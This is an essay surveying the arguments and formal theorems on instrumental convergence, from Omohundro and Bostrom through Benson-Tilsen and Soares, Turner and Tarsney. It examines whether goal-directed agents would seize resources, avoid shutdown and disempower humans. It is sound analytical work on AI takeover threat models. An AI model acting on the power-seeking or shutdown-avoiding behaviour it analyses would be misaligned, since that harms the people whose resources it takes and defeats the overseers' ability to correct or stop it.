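# Would goal-directed agents tend to acquire resources whatever their goals? The physical and evolutionary arguments

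## What the claim says and who made it

In the study of risks from artificial intelligence, instrumental convergence is the hypothesis that agents with very different goals would adopt many of the same means, such as acquiring resources, staying in operation and keeping their goals unchanged. If the hypothesis holds, a capable machine with a harmless purpose might compete with people for energy, land, money and computing hardware, even though nobody designed it to. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro developed the idea in talks and papers in 2007 and 2008, and in 2012 the philosopher Nick Bostrom gave it the wording that many later discussions start from. The dispute is over how much follows from the usefulness of resources, which few critics deny.

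### The vocabulary

A goal-directed agent is a system that chooses its actions by how likely they are to bring about some goal. People and companies fit this description, and software might too, whatever its internal workings. A final goal is something an agent wants for its own sake, while an instrumental goal is something it wants because it helps with something else. Money is an instrumental goal for a family saving for a house and a final goal for a miser. An instrumental goal is convergent when it serves a very wide range of final goals, as money does for hospitals, football clubs and drug cartels.

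A resource is anything usable for many ends. In *Transcript of Singularity Summit Talk*, Omohundro (2007) listed four basic physical resources: space, time, matter and free energy. Money and computing capacity also count, since money buys the others and a computer is matter that uses free energy to calculate. Free energy is the part of a system's energy that can do work. For example, a tank of hot water beside a tank of cold water can drive a small engine. If the water is mixed, it holds as much energy as before, but the engine no longer has a temperature difference to run on. Physicists and ecologists also use "available energy" and "exergy" for closely related quantities.

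Much of the debate concerns an idealised agent, the expected-utility maximiser. Its goal takes the form of a utility function, a rule that gives each possible outcome a number, higher for outcomes that the agent prefers. For every action open to it, the agent multiplies the utility of each outcome by the probability that the action leads there, and adds up the results:

EU(*a*) = Σ P(*o* | *a*) × U(*o*)

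Here *a* is an action and the sum runs over all outcomes *o*. The agent takes the action with the highest total.

Some things gather resources without choosing to. Natural selection is the process by which inherited traits become more common over generations because their bearers leave more offspring. It can fill a forest with tall trees that catch the light without any tree weighing its options.

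### Omohundro's chess robot

Omohundro's usual example is a robot that plays chess. Its utility function is the number of games it will win in the future, and doesn't mention energy, hardware or money. Some invented numbers show why it would seek them anyway. Suppose the robot can either play for a month on its present processor and win 100 games, or first try to obtain a faster one. If it succeeds, it wins 140 games in the month, and if it fails, it wins 95, because the attempt took time. At even odds the attempt is worth 0.5 × 140 + 0.5 × 95 = 117.5 games, so an expected-utility maximiser makes it, and would do so at any chance of success above one in nine. The same reasoning applies if the goal is to prove theorems or cure patients, and the calculation takes no account of who owned the faster processor.

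In the Summit talk, Omohundro extended this reasoning to space, where most matter and energy lie: "You're building a chess machine, and the damn thing wants to build a spaceship." Omohundro (2013) later applied it to money in *Rational agents have universal drives*, pointing out that the robot could use money to buy chess books and hire tutors, and so would have reason to rob banks.

All this assumes an agent that ranks outcomes consistently and weighs them by probability, and many AI systems work quite differently. In *The Nature of Self-Improving Artificial Intelligence*, Omohundro (2007) argued that self-improvement would make such systems converge on the design described in John von Neumann's work on economic choice, because inconsistent agents waste resources. Someone who prefers San Francisco to Palo Alto, Berkeley to San Francisco, and Palo Alto to Berkeley would drive in circles,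 wasting fuel and time without ending up anywhere better. The expected-utility theorem generalises this example by showing that an agent free of all such weaknesses behaves as if it maximised expected utility. Natural selection removes a weakness only once the environment exposes it, and as an example of one that remained, Omohundro recalled a bird that attacked its own reflection in a car bumper every day for a month. A machine able to inspect and rewrite itself could look for its weaknesses before the environment exposed them.

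Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, doubted that this gives every agent a reason to become fully consistent. An agent that expects to meet nobody who could exploit its inconsistencies loses little by keeping them, and it saves the effort of removing them. Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, the transcript of a March 2008 lecture, had similarly said that agents have an incentive to repair their irrationalities when the repair does not take too many resources. Bostrom's point weakens the prediction that agents will become perfect maximisers more than it weakens the prediction that they will seek resources. Even a somewhat inconsistent agent could work out that a faster processor would help it win more games, though it is harder to predict how much the agent would give up to get one.

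Omohundro called the behaviours that follow from this reasoning "drives", a word that has caused some confusion. *The Basic AI Drives* (2007; published in a conference volume in February 2008) defines them as "tendencies which will be present unless explicitly counteracted". The Summit talk had listed four: using resources more efficiently, preserving oneself, acquiring more resources, and finding new ways to turn resources into utility. None of these requires an urge. The robot seeks a faster processor because it calculates that this is worth doing, and it would drop the plan if it calculated otherwise. Similarly, most adults have good reason to file a tax return, since not filing would cause trouble that interferes with nearly everything else they want, but we wouldn't say they have a drive to file one. Bostrom avoids the word "drive" because these behaviours don't require an urge.

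Designers could counteract the drive by writing limits on resource use into the goal itself, though Omohundro expected the pressure to acquire more to persist. They could also build in respect for property. Society could deter theft through punishment. In a November 2007 talk, Omohundro said that even agents without a conscience behave properly where punishment reliably exceeds what they hope to gain. Allowing for such counteraction makes the claim reasonable but hard to test. A machine that leaves resources alone is not a counterexample if something in its goals or surroundings restrains it, so the claim's practical importance depends largely on how common and how strong such restraints would be.

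Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, made a similar point with a mathematical goal. A machine trying to prove the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture with consequences for how the prime numbers are distributed, might consume the Earth to build supercomputers that would speed up its search. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) records that Levent Alpöge released a proof of the hypothesis on 20 November 2026, found with Anthropic's AI model Claude. The proof runs to about 17 million lines in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, and the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct a day later (*Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). Finding a proof without consuming the Earth does little to weaken Minsky's point, because the proof is his imagined machine's overriding goal and the machine cannot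 know beforehand how much searching it will take. More computing capacity improves its prospects until it finds the proof, even if a small part of that capacity would have been enough.

### Bostrom's formulation

Bostrom paired instrumental convergence with the orthogonality thesis, which holds that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal. A superintelligence, meaning an agent whose reasoning far exceeds that of humans, might want only to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay, or to calculate digits of pi for ever. An observer could then infer little about its final goals from its intelligence alone. Bostrom offers instrumental convergence as one way to predict its behaviour despite this.

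Bostrom argues that some instrumental goals are convergent, meaning that achieving them makes an agent more likely to achieve its final goal, across "a wide range of final goals" and many different situations. He concludes that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. The goals he discusses are self-preservation, keeping one's final goals intact, improving one's own reasoning, developing better technology and acquiring resources. The claim allows for exceptions, since it covers "many" agents and "a wide range" of goals rather than all of them.

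Bostrom considers whether a machine would seek more resources than the hardware it needs to run. People accumulate wealth far beyond their bodily needs, often for social reasons such as gaining status, mates, friends and influence. A machine with no society around it would lack these reasons, so it might not seek more. Bostrom replies that the value of resources depends on what the available technology can do with them. With mature technology, an agent could convert almost any matter and energy into faster or longer-running computation, backup systems or defences, which would be of some use even to an agent whose goal was to count grains of sand.

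The paper's broadest conclusion is that a superintelligence without serious rivals would acquire resources without limit under a very wide range of final goals. Weaker agents may find that gathering more isn't worth the effort, because they lack easy ways to get resources or turn them into anything useful. An agent among equals may find that others already hold the available resources. Bostrom conceded that nobody yet fully understood how such strategic considerations would change the reasons to acquire resources. These are large exceptions, because people often apply the thesis to machines that work among people and other machines.

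### Usefulness, pursuit and extreme pursuit

Bostrom's formulation passes from what would help an agent to what the agent will do. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that this step needs support of its own, as Thorstad had in 2023 and as the philosopher Dmitri Gallow does too. Thorstad then adds a distinction about degree. For resources, the distinctions yield these claims:

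- The usefulness claim: more resources would help achieve most final goals.
- The pursuit claim: most capable agents would therefore try to acquire more resources.
- The extreme pursuit claim: they would do so to a degree that disempowers humanity if they succeed.

Thorstad calls them Goal Realization, Goal Pursuit and Catastrophic Goal Pursuit. They cover instrumental goals in general, and Thorstad writes mostly about power, the ability to bring about a wide range of outcomes. Resources are one source of power.

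Agents may not pursue everything that would be useful to them, because they usually care about more than one thing. Thorstad could use money for many goals but also cares about other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law, and so would not rob a bank even if guaranteed to get away with it. When agents do pursue something, there is also the question of how far they will go to get it. Nearly everyone wants to be paid for their work, but far fewer people will seriously harm others for money, and hardly anyone seeks permanent control over humanity. Thorstad adds that this is only partly because they would be unlikely to succeed, since most people find the prospect of ruling the world unappealing.

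Thorstad quotes several recent definitions of instrumental convergence, by Leonard Dung and by Richard Ngo and Adam Bales among others, that state only the usefulness claim. Someone can accept such a definition without accepting anything about what machines will do, but the fears about AI depend on the extreme pursuit claim.

This is easy to miss in the chess robot example, because Omohundro gave the robot a single goal. It weighs a faster processor only against the chess it would forgo to get one. It therefore pursues almost automatically whatever would help its chess more than getting it would hurt, and it goes to extremes wherever overpowering people would win more games than leaving them alone. A person with a conscience and many other concerns is a very different case. Omohundro knew this, and his proviso about counteraction covers it, because a second goal that gives weight to other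 people can counteract a drive.

Omohundro and Thorstad disagree less about logic than about what to expect by default. In his November 2007 talk, Omohundro held that AI systems would not be altruistic unless people built altruism into them. Thorstad, writing after the arrival of language models trained on huge amounts of human text, points out that such models already show considerable moral understanding. He puts the burden of proof on those who predict catastrophe to show that machines will care so little about the consequences that they find disempowering humanity acceptable. That seems fair, though a system can understand a moral reason without acting on it, and if the orthogonality thesis is true, intelligence alone does not give a system scruples.

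Writers have argued for the claim from choice, physics and selection. Omohundro and Bostrom argued from choice. They started with an agent that has a goal and worked out which actions would serve it, and later authors extended this approach by proving theorems for agents whose goal is unknown. The argument from physics starts with the free energy and matter that thinking and acting require. The argument from selection doesn't require goals. It starts with populations in which members that capture more energy leave more descendants, an idea Alfred Lotka put forward in 1922.

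## A formal model of an agent that gathers resources

Omohundro argued from examples such as the chess robot. In *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016) built a small mathematical universe to prove when an agent would take resources from a place it doesn't care about. Most theorems on the subject build on a model of power by Alex Turner and colleagues, and Thorstad names Benson-Tilsen and Soares's work as the exception. The mathematics is easy, and Benson-Tilsen and Soares expected the theorems to seem trivial to anyone who already found Omohundro's argument obvious. The model is useful mainly because it makes the argument's conditions explicit, so we can ask whether they hold.

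### The parts of the model

The universe consists of *n* regions, each of which is in some state at every time step. One region might be a city and another an asteroid. At each step, the agent chooses an action for every region. That action and the region's current state fully determine its next state.

The agent also has a pool of resources. Before acting, it divides as much of the pool as it likes among the regions, and its options in a region depend on what it has allocated there. An action may use resources up, return them or produce new ones. Returned and new resources join the unallocated part of the pool for the next step. Doing nothing is always possible and needs no resources. Resources here include equipment, such as a machine the agent needs to turn ore into steel or a rocket it needs to act in a distant region.

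The agent's utility is a sum with one term per region, and it depends only on the state in which the universe ends up:

U(*s*) = U₁(*s*₁) + U₂(*s*₂) + … + Uₙ(*s*ₙ)

The agent is an expected-utility maximiser that is certain of every outcome, so it follows whichever feasible plan gives the highest total utility. It is indifferent to region *i* if Uᵢ has the same value in every state of that region, in which case it acts there only to increase the utility it gets from other regions.

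The theorems use some further terms. A null action yields no resources beyond those the agent put in. A cheap lunch is a plan for a single region in which every action returns at least the resources it used and at least one action returns more. A free lunch is a cheap lunch that needs no resources to start. A cheap lunch is compatible with a plan for the other regions if it uses only resources that the plan leaves idle.

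Benson-Tilsen and Soares illustrate a "cheap lunch" with solar panels, which eventually generate as much energy as it took to make them. Their formal definition is stricter, since each action must return its inputs within one time step. Solar panels meet it only if the step is long enough for them to generate that much energy.

### The theorems

By Theorem 1, if an agent is indifferent to region *i* and some optimal plan is compatible with a cheap lunch there, then at least one optimal plan includes a non-null action in region *i*. To see why, take an optimal plan that is compatible with the cheap lunch but draws nothing from the region, and replace its actions there with the cheap lunch. The agent's pool is never smaller than under the old plan, so the rest of the plan still works. Only region *i* can end up in a different state, and the agent is indifferent to it, so the new plan is also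 optimal. A free lunch is compatible with every plan, so if region *i* offers one, the result holds whatever the agent wants elsewhere.

This tells us only that the agent wouldn't mind taking the resources. A prediction that it will take them requires a use for them. Let *u* be the highest utility the agent can get from the other regions while drawing nothing from region *i*. Let *b* be a plan for those other regions that needs extra resources, and suppose that a compatible cheap lunch in region *i* supplies them in time. Theorem 2 then says, for an indifferent agent:

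If U(*b*) > *u*, every optimal plan includes a non-null action in region *i*.

Region *i* adds the same constant *k* to the total whatever happens to it. Taking the lunch and following *b* gives U(*b*) + *k*. This is larger than *u* + *k*, the most a plan can give without drawing on the region, so a plan that leaves the region's resources alone cannot be optimal.

Theorem 3 extends this to an agent that does care about the region. Let Δᵢ be the difference in utility between the best and the worst state of region *i*, which is the most the agent could lose by ruining it. Under the other conditions of Theorem 2:

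If U(*b*) > *u* + Δᵢ, every optimal plan includes a non-null action in region *i*.

If the agent takes the lunch, its total utility is at least U(*b*) + min Uᵢ, which is what it gets if the region ends up in its worst state. A plan that draws nothing from the region yields at most *u* + max Uᵢ, since it can do no better than leave the region in its best state. The inequality makes the first total larger than the second, so an agent will refrain only if the most it could lose in the region is at least as large as its gain elsewhere. Even then, it may still take the lunch, since doing so might do the region little damage.

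Benson-Tilsen and Soares introduce these results with the claim that rational agents will "tend to seize all available resources", but the theorems prove less than that. They give exact conditions under which the usefulness claim holds, and under which a perfect maximiser would act on it. A plan satisfies the theorems' conclusion if it contains a single non-null action. Demolishing the houses in a region for their bricks is such an action, but so is selling the inhabitants a book, if the sale brings in money. The theorems don't establish the extreme pursuit claim, which also depends on how much the agent gains by taking everything.

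### The Bit Universe

In the paper's worked example, the Bit Universe, the agent does go to extremes. The universe is divided into regions with the same number of bits, and each bit is 0, 1 or X. The values 0 and 1 stand for ordered matter, and X stands for disorder, like ash. At each step the agent may burn one bit in each region, which yields a unit of energy and permanently turns the bit into X. It can spend a unit of energy in a region to switch one bit there from 0 to 1 or back. Its utility is the number of 1s at the end, with each 1 weighted according to its region.

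Suppose there are two regions of three bits each. People live in region *h*, which starts as 0 1 1. Region *g* starts as 0 0 0 and has a weight of 1. The agent begins with no energy.

The first case is an agent that is indifferent to *h*. If it leaves *h* alone, it has to burn one bit of *g* to switch another, and it cannot turn the remaining bit into a 1, so it ends with a single 1 and *u* = 1. If it burns the three bits of *h* instead, it gets three units of energy, turns *g* into 1 1 1 and reaches *u* = 3. Since 3 is more than 1, Theorem 2 applies, and *h* ends as X X X. More generally, Benson-Tilsen and Soares prove that an indifferent agent burns all the bits in *h*, or all but one, whenever the other regions contain at least as many 0s as *h* has bits.

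Now let the agent care about *h*, with a weight *w* on each 1 there. Working through the options gives these best plans:

| Weight *w* on region *h* | Region *h* ends as | Region *g* ends as | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | X X X | 1 1 1 | 3 |
| Between 0.5 and 1 | X 1 1 | 1 1 X | 2 + 2*w* |
| Above 1 | 1 1 1 | 1 X X | 1 + 3*w* |

An agent that cares only a little about region *h* still strips it. With a weight *w* between 0.5 and 1, it spares the 1s in *h* and burns only the 0, which is worth nothing to it. Region *h* can be worth anything from 0 to 3*w*, so Theorem 3 guarantees some burning there when 3 > 1 + 3*w*, or *w* < 2/3. The agent in fact keeps burning until *w* reaches 1, so burning can continue above the threshold the theorem gives.

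The agent changes *h* whatever weight it gives the region. Benson-Tilsen and Soares conclude that people living in *h* would be unlikely to get what they want, because human preferences are complicated and the agent pushes every region to an extreme. Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, objects that designers choose the weights and could easily give the human region a high one, so that resources would flow into it. The bottom row of the table supports this objection, since the agent burns part of *g* for the benefit of *h*. But the agent also overwrites the 0 in *h*, which the inhabitants may have had good reasons to keep. Setting a high weight is easier than specifying what the agent should count.

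An agent with a different kind of goal would leave the region alone. Suppose the agent assigns 3 to *h* staying exactly 0 1 1 and 0 to any other state of *h*. Leaving *h* alone then gives 3 + 1 = 4, while stripping it gives 3. The Bit Universe's bleak result therefore depends on the agent counting 1s and doesn't follow from the general theorems.

Thorstad also suggests having the agent multiply each plan's utility by its estimate of the probability that people would judge the plan morally non-catastrophic. If the indifferent agent gave stripping *h* a probability of 0.2, the plan's value would fall from 3 to 0.6, below the 1 available without touching the region. This method depends on the estimate being accurate. An agent that compares many plans is likely to pick one whose acceptability it has overestimated, so the method would need testing on the plans the agent actually selects.

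### What happens when the assumptions fail

Extra resources cannot hurt the agent in this model, because it can leave them idle without penalty. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) states the general principle that if an agent gains new options while its old ones stay available at the same value and with no added penalty, the best result it can expect doesn't get worse. The paper adds that acquiring resources in practice may take time, change the environment or provoke a response from others.

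None of these costs appears in the Bit Universe. The chess robot gave up playing time to seek a faster processor, but here the agent works in all regions at once and can add further steps to its plan whenever they help. (For the same reason, the existence of richer resources elsewhere doesn't protect a region: the agent can mine the asteroid and the city in the same step.)

Suppose instead that taking resources from region *i* reduces the utility of the agent's other projects by *c*. Theorem 1 can then fail however small *c* is, because it relied on the plan with the cheap lunch being exactly as good as the plan without it. Theorem 2 still holds if the gain exceeds this loss, so that U(*b*) > *u* + *c*. Theorem 3 needs U(*b*) > *u* + Δᵢ + *c*.

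The responses of others can make *c* large. Imagine a seller who earns 3 from an honest sale and would earn only 2 by cheating, so customers trust the seller and buy. A machine that makes convincing fakes raises the payoff from cheating to 4. Customers who know about the machine stay away, and the seller earns nothing. The machine improved one of the seller's options and worsened none, yet the seller would be better off without it. This harm requires that the parties have something to gain from each other. *I'd Rather Stay Stupid* (2013) proves that it cannot occur in a two-player game in which the payoffs always add up to the same total, because raising one player's payoffs for every combination of moves never leaves that player worse off in such a game. A pure fight over a fixed stock of energy would be a game of this kind, but most dealings between a machine and the people around it would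 not.

The agent is also more or less omniscient. Benson-Tilsen and Soares list this as a limit of the model, because no real system can search every possible plan. Without this assumption, the theorems still describe the best plan, but the agent might not find it. An uncertain agent must also weigh the risk of failure, as the chess robot did.

Limited knowledge gives an agent new reasons to gather resources too. The faster processor that the chess robot sought would not help an agent that already knows the best plan. Assuming omniscience makes the model's predictions sharper but leaves out one of the most familiar motives for acquiring resources. Benson-Tilsen and Soares suggest that a model of limited agents might reveal convergent instrumental goals that theirs lacks, such as acquiring computing power or information that is hard to compute.

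Theorems 2 and 3 concern only optimal plans, so they don't apply to an agent that doesn't truly maximise. In 1956 Herbert Simon proposed agents that accept any plan whose utility passes a threshold. With a threshold of 1, such an agent could fill its quota in *g* without touching *h*, but it could also strip *h*, since that plan passes too. Benson-Tilsen and Soares point out that it might even pass the threshold by building a powerful maximiser to do the job. As Sienicki and Sienicki note, training a system with rewards doesn't establish that it maximises reward when people use it, so anyone who applies the theorems to such a system needs separate evidence about how it chooses.

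In the proofs, regions affect each other only through the agent's pool of resources. Benson-Tilsen and Soares concede that the physical world isn't divided this way. Suppose a data centre in *g* takes its cooling water from a river that runs through *h*. If the agent fells the forests in *h*, the river silts up and the data centre overheats. All three theorems can then fail, because the proofs assume that gathering resources in *h* leaves the results elsewhere unchanged. An agent's values may not divide by region either. If it wants a factory in *g* to have customers in *h*, it has no separate value for *h*, and it makes little sense to ask whether it is indifferent to that region. These connections don't always give the agent a reason to leave *h* alone, though. It might dam the river for the sake of *g* even if it had no other use for *h*.

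The model doesn't properly handle rivals of equal strength. People can live in a region, but the agent treats them as part of its surroundings and predicts their reactions exactly. With a capable rival, whether a lunch is cheap depends on the rival's moves. The agent might burn the bits in *h* and then lose the energy in a raid, or use more energy guarding it than it gained. Theorem 2 then no longer applies, because it assumes that the lunch reliably supplies the resources for *b*. No single plan is even best until we specify how the rival will act. Benson-Tilsen and Soares also acknowledge this limit, and accept that a machine not much stronger than humanity as a whole might do best by trading with people.

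Another limit they list is that the agent is outside the universe it acts on. It has no body to maintain, and its thinking uses no energy. To represent its death, they would have to add a special rule, for example that it loses all its useful actions once certain regions enter certain states. This limit probably makes the model understate the case for acquiring resources, because an agent inside the universe would need them for its own upkeep as well as for its projects.

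### Removing the incentive or managing it

Benson-Tilsen and Soares see two ways to avoid the danger. Designers could refrain from building powerful maximisers, or they could give such agents goals that create the right incentives in the regions where people live. *New paper* (2015), an announcement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Soares was executive director, connects the first approach with research on corrigibility. Researchers in that field try to design agents that avoid dangerous behaviour even when their goals are wrong.

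Fourie (2025), in *Instrumental Goals in Advanced AI Systems*, doubts that designers can remove such incentives and argues for managing them instead. Fourie uses Aristotle's distinction between effects that follow from what a thing is and effects that arise by coincidence. A saw cuts wood because it is sharp, but it injures someone only if that person happens to mishandle it. Fourie compares instrumental goals to the cutting because they follow from how the system is made, even though its designers didn't intend them. Removing them would change the system so much that it no longer served its purpose. The January 2026 revision adds Aristotle's idea of hypothetical necessity, by which a saw must be made of something hard if it is to cut.

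The Bit Universe suggests that this is partly right. Energy from *h* would always help the agent make more 1s in *g*, however it values *h*. But the agent that wanted *h* to stay as it was left the region alone and still produced one 1 in *g*, instead of three. Whether an incentive is structural therefore depends on the goal and the surroundings as well as on how the system is built, and designers have some control over all of these.

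One of the management measures in Fourie's revision is a shorter planning horizon. In this model, the agent has to burn a bit before it can switch anything, and it can switch only one bit in *g* per step. In four steps it can burn all of *h* and fill *g* with 1s, which yields two more 1s than leaving *h* alone. In two steps it can produce only a single 1 in *g*, whichever region it burns, so it gains nothing by burning *h*. But an agent with such a short horizon cannot carry out longer plans of any kind, including many that people would want from it.

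## What can be predicted about an agent whose goal is unknown

In the Bit Universe, the agent's treatment of a region depended on what it wanted there. Nobody knows what future machines will want, so several authors imagine drawing an agent's goal at random from all possible goals and ask what the agent would probably do. Suppose a stranger can have either £100 in cash or a £100 voucher for a fishing shop. Even if you know nothing about the stranger, you can predict that they will probably take the cash, because it buys fishing tackle and nearly everything else. If the choice is between the fishing voucher and one for the theatre, you can only guess. Much of the dispute is about whether a machine's decision to gather resources is more like the first choice or the second, and about what drawing a goal "at random" should mean.

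### Counting goals by swapping rewards

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) developed the first formal theory of this kind in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*. Their agent moves through a Markov decision process, a finite set of states connected by actions, in which each state has a reward. A policy specifies an action for every state, and an optimal policy collects the most reward over time. A reward one step away is worth γ times as much as the same reward now, where γ, the discount rate, is between 0 and 1.

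In the main example, the agent starts between two rooms and can go left, go right or shut down for good. The right-hand room has two states, and the agent can stay in either indefinitely. The left-hand room also has two, but the agent can stay in only one and must leave the other after a single step. The agent can never return to the start.

Turner and colleagues define the power of a state *s* as follows:

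POWER(*s*, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) · E[V\*(*s*, γ) − R(*s*)]

Here R(*s*) is the reward for being in *s*, V\*(*s*, γ) is the largest total discounted reward the agent can collect starting from *s*, and E averages over the reward functions the agent might have. The formula subtracts R(*s*) because the agent has no control over the state it is already in. The factor in front converts the total, which would otherwise grow without limit as γ approaches 1, into an average per step. POWER measures how well an agent at *s* would do, on average, if it received a random goal and pursued it perfectly.

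Suppose each state's reward is an independent random number between 0 and 1. An agent that has shut down can receive only one number, so its POWER is 1/2. An agent in the right-hand room can take the larger of two numbers, so its POWER is 2/3. An agent in the left-hand room can visit the second state only every other step, so its POWER falls from about 2/3 if it is very impatient to 7/12 if it is very patient.

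These figures depend on the assumed distribution of rewards. If we were sure that the agent wanted only to shut down, the shutdown state would have the most POWER. To reduce this dependence, Turner and colleagues take any reward function and consider every way of reassigning its rewards among the states. Suppose a patient agent must end up in one of three states, shutdown or either state of the right-hand room. The rewards 1, 2 and 3 can be assigned to these states in six ways. Shutdown gets the 3 in two of them, and in the other four the agent does better by entering the room. With a hundred possible end states and no equal rewards, 99% of assignments favour staying in operation.

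The general proof pairs reward functions. Going right gives the agent a copy of everything that going left would give it, and something more. Whenever a reward function makes left better, swapping the rewards between the matching states produces one that makes right better. At least as many permutations of any reward function therefore favour right as favour left, which is all that "most" means in the theorems. If the additional options include one that some goal would single out as best, then for at least some reward functions more permutations favour right than left.

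Turner and colleagues proved that, for any discount rate, keeping options open in this way is optimal for most permutations. The proof requires an exact symmetry that few environments have. A looser symmetry is enough for an agent that cares only about its long-run average reward, because that average depends only on the states it ends up in or keeps cycling through. Such an agent tends not to end up in any given state, including shutdown, which is usually a single state. In the video game Pac-Man, being caught by a ghost leads to one frozen screen, while staying alive keeps thousands of other endings possible. Most reward functions therefore favour staying alive, although few of them resemble the game's score.

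This depends on the agent being patient. When γ is 0, the agent looks only one step ahead, and with independent, identically distributed rewards it is as likely to go left as right. Even for a patient agent, gaining POWER may be a detour. POWER averages the benefit across goals, so a few goals that benefit enormously can raise it while adding little to the number of goals that benefit.

None of the theorems is about gathering resources. Turner and colleagues conjecture that very patient agents would tend to accumulate resources to the detriment of other agents, but they call this an extrapolation from their results and say they do not yet formally understand whether, when or why seeking POWER disempowers others. The conjecture is natural because money and energy open up options, but collecting them takes time and closes off other options, and the theorems apply only when one action preserves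 a copy of the options available after the other.

### From perfect agents to trained ones

Real systems are rarely optimal, but Turner and Prasad Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, showed that the argument only requires a decision procedure to be retargetable, meaning roughly that a change of goal redirects its choices. In the earlier example with end states worth 1, 2 and 3, suppose the agent accepts anything worth at least 2 and picks at random among the acceptable states. Averaged over the six assignments, it shuts down a third of the time, as often as the maximiser. The same is true of an agent that always picks the worst state, and of one that ignores the rewards and picks at random. So in this example the tendency to avoid shutdown comes from the number of alternatives, not the agent's skill. Turner's doctoral dissertation, *On Avoiding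 Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), adds that the more power an action offers, the larger the proportion of goals that lead to it.

Training also makes some goals more likely than others. Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar (2023) therefore assumed that a trained agent acquires some goal consistent with its training, and reasoned about the set of all such goals. If a warehouse robot trained in a building without an off switch, its training rewards would fit goals that rank being switched off high, low or anywhere between. The counting could then be repeated over the states that training left unranked. *The Veto Variable* (2026) points out that this approach still involves idealisation, since it replaces the idealisation of a perfect agent with an assumption about training.

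Turner has since become much more sceptical about what the theorems imply for real systems. The 2019 paper treats reward as the thing a trained agent will maximise, which Turner now argues is a mistake. During training, reward is a signal that an algorithm uses to adjust a network, and the resulting network may pursue something else, or nothing in particular. Turner's dissertation put the chance that unaligned AI would wipe out humanity within fifty years at about 70%, but two years later, in *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong* (2024), Turner wrote that the picture of reward-maximising agents had misdirected thousands of hours of work on power-seeking theorems. The proofs still apply to agents that choose actions for consequences they care about, but they don't establish whether training produces such agents.

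### Power as a range of lotteries

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, assumes only that the agent maximises expected utility, not that it receives a reward at each step. The agent follows a branching path of choices and chance events until it reaches one of finitely many outcomes. Each plan gives each outcome a probability, and Tarsney calls this set of probabilities a lottery. A position gives an agent more power if it offers a wider range of lotteries.

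A random agent draws its utility function from a probability distribution that meets these conditions:

- Swapping the utilities of any outcomes leaves a utility function exactly as likely as before.
- The distribution rules out no region of possible utility functions.
- The agent has zero probability of valuing every outcome equally.

Tarsney's results must hold for every distribution of this kind. When options are equally good, the agent chooses among them at random.

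One position has more power than another *by inclusion* if it offers every lottery that the other does and at least one more. For example, suppose one door leads to tea and a second leads to a choice of tea or coffee. Leaving aside agents that like both equally, a random agent prefers coffee half the time, and then it takes the second door. If it prefers tea, the doors are equally good and it is equally likely to take either. Overall, it takes the second door three times in four. Tarsney proves that a random agent is always more likely, though not certain, to choose the position with more power by inclusion.

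Power *by interiority* is a stricter condition, because the better position must extend the range of lotteries in every direction. Suppose one position gives an equal chance of three outcomes, and a second gives the same chances but lets the agent shift up to ten percentage points of probability from any outcome to any other. Any agent that prefers one outcome to another does better in the second position, because it can shift probability towards the outcome it prefers. A random agent therefore chooses the second position with probability 1, and would even accept a small enough risk of a bad outcome to get there.

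Money, energy and computing capacity seem to fit this description, since they raise the chance of success at many different tasks. Tarsney makes the connection but calls it tenuous, because the assumption that resources help with any end whatever requires a good deal of idealisation. Resources can easily fail to meet the definition. If an agent can already bring about its most preferred outcome for certain, further resources cannot make that outcome likelier, so the agent gains nothing from them. Getting resources also removes options. An agent that spends a year earning money can no longer choose the lotteries that required spending that year on something else. Tarsney accepts that most choices involve such trade-offs, and that inclusion and interiority will rarely if ever rank the options that a real agent faces.

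Inclusion applies more easily to survival and information. A living agent can usually bring about whatever would happen after its death by doing nothing, and it has other options too. An agent that receives free information can ignore it and act as it would have without it.

To compare more options, Tarsney stops asking which outcomes a position offers and asks only how wide its range is. A position has at least as much power *by permuted inclusion* if, after some relabelling of the outcomes, it offers every lottery that the other does. It has strictly more if it also offers others. This makes many more positions comparable but gives a weaker prediction: a random agent is at least as likely to choose the larger set, and sometimes no likelier. Tarsney's example is a choice between going up, which leads to a single lottery, and going down, which leads to a further choice between two:

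| Option | Outcome 1 | Outcome 2 | Outcome 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/6 |
| Down, lottery A | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/6 |
| Down, lottery B | 1/6 | 2/3 | 1/6 |

If we swap the labels of outcomes 1 and 2, the lottery for going up turns into lottery A. Going down offers lottery B as well, so it gives strictly more power by permuted inclusion. Now write *u*₁ and *u*₂ for the agent's utilities for outcomes 1 and 2. The third outcome has the same probability everywhere and cancels out:

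EU(up) − EU(A) = (*u*₁ − *u*₂)/6

EU(up) − EU(B) = (*u*₁ − *u*₂)/3

Both differences are positive if the agent prefers outcome 1 and negative if it prefers outcome 2. A random agent is equally likely to have either preference, so it goes up half the time. Lottery B makes going down more valuable to agents that would have gone down anyway, but it doesn't lead any other agents to go down.

Tarsney can restore a firmer prediction by combining relabelling with interiority. If the relabelled set fits inside the larger one with room to spare in every direction, a random agent is more likely to choose the larger set, though this alone doesn't guarantee it.

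Tarsney proves that no definition of power can rank every pair of positions and still predict which one a random agent would choose. In a four-outcome version of the example used in the proof, one position lets the agent eliminate an outcome of its choice and gives the other three equal chances. Another lets it raise one outcome to a probability of 1/2, which leaves the others at 1/6 each. An agent that is easy to please, with one outcome worth 0 and the rest worth 1, expects 1 from eliminating the bad outcome and 5/6 from raising a good one. An agent that is hard to please, with one outcome worth 1 and the rest worth 0, expects 1/3 from eliminating an outcome and 1/2 from raising the one it wants. Tarsney's conditions allow nearly all random agents to be easy to please, or nearly all to be hard to please, so we cannot say which position such an agent is likelier to choose unless we know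 something about how picky it is.

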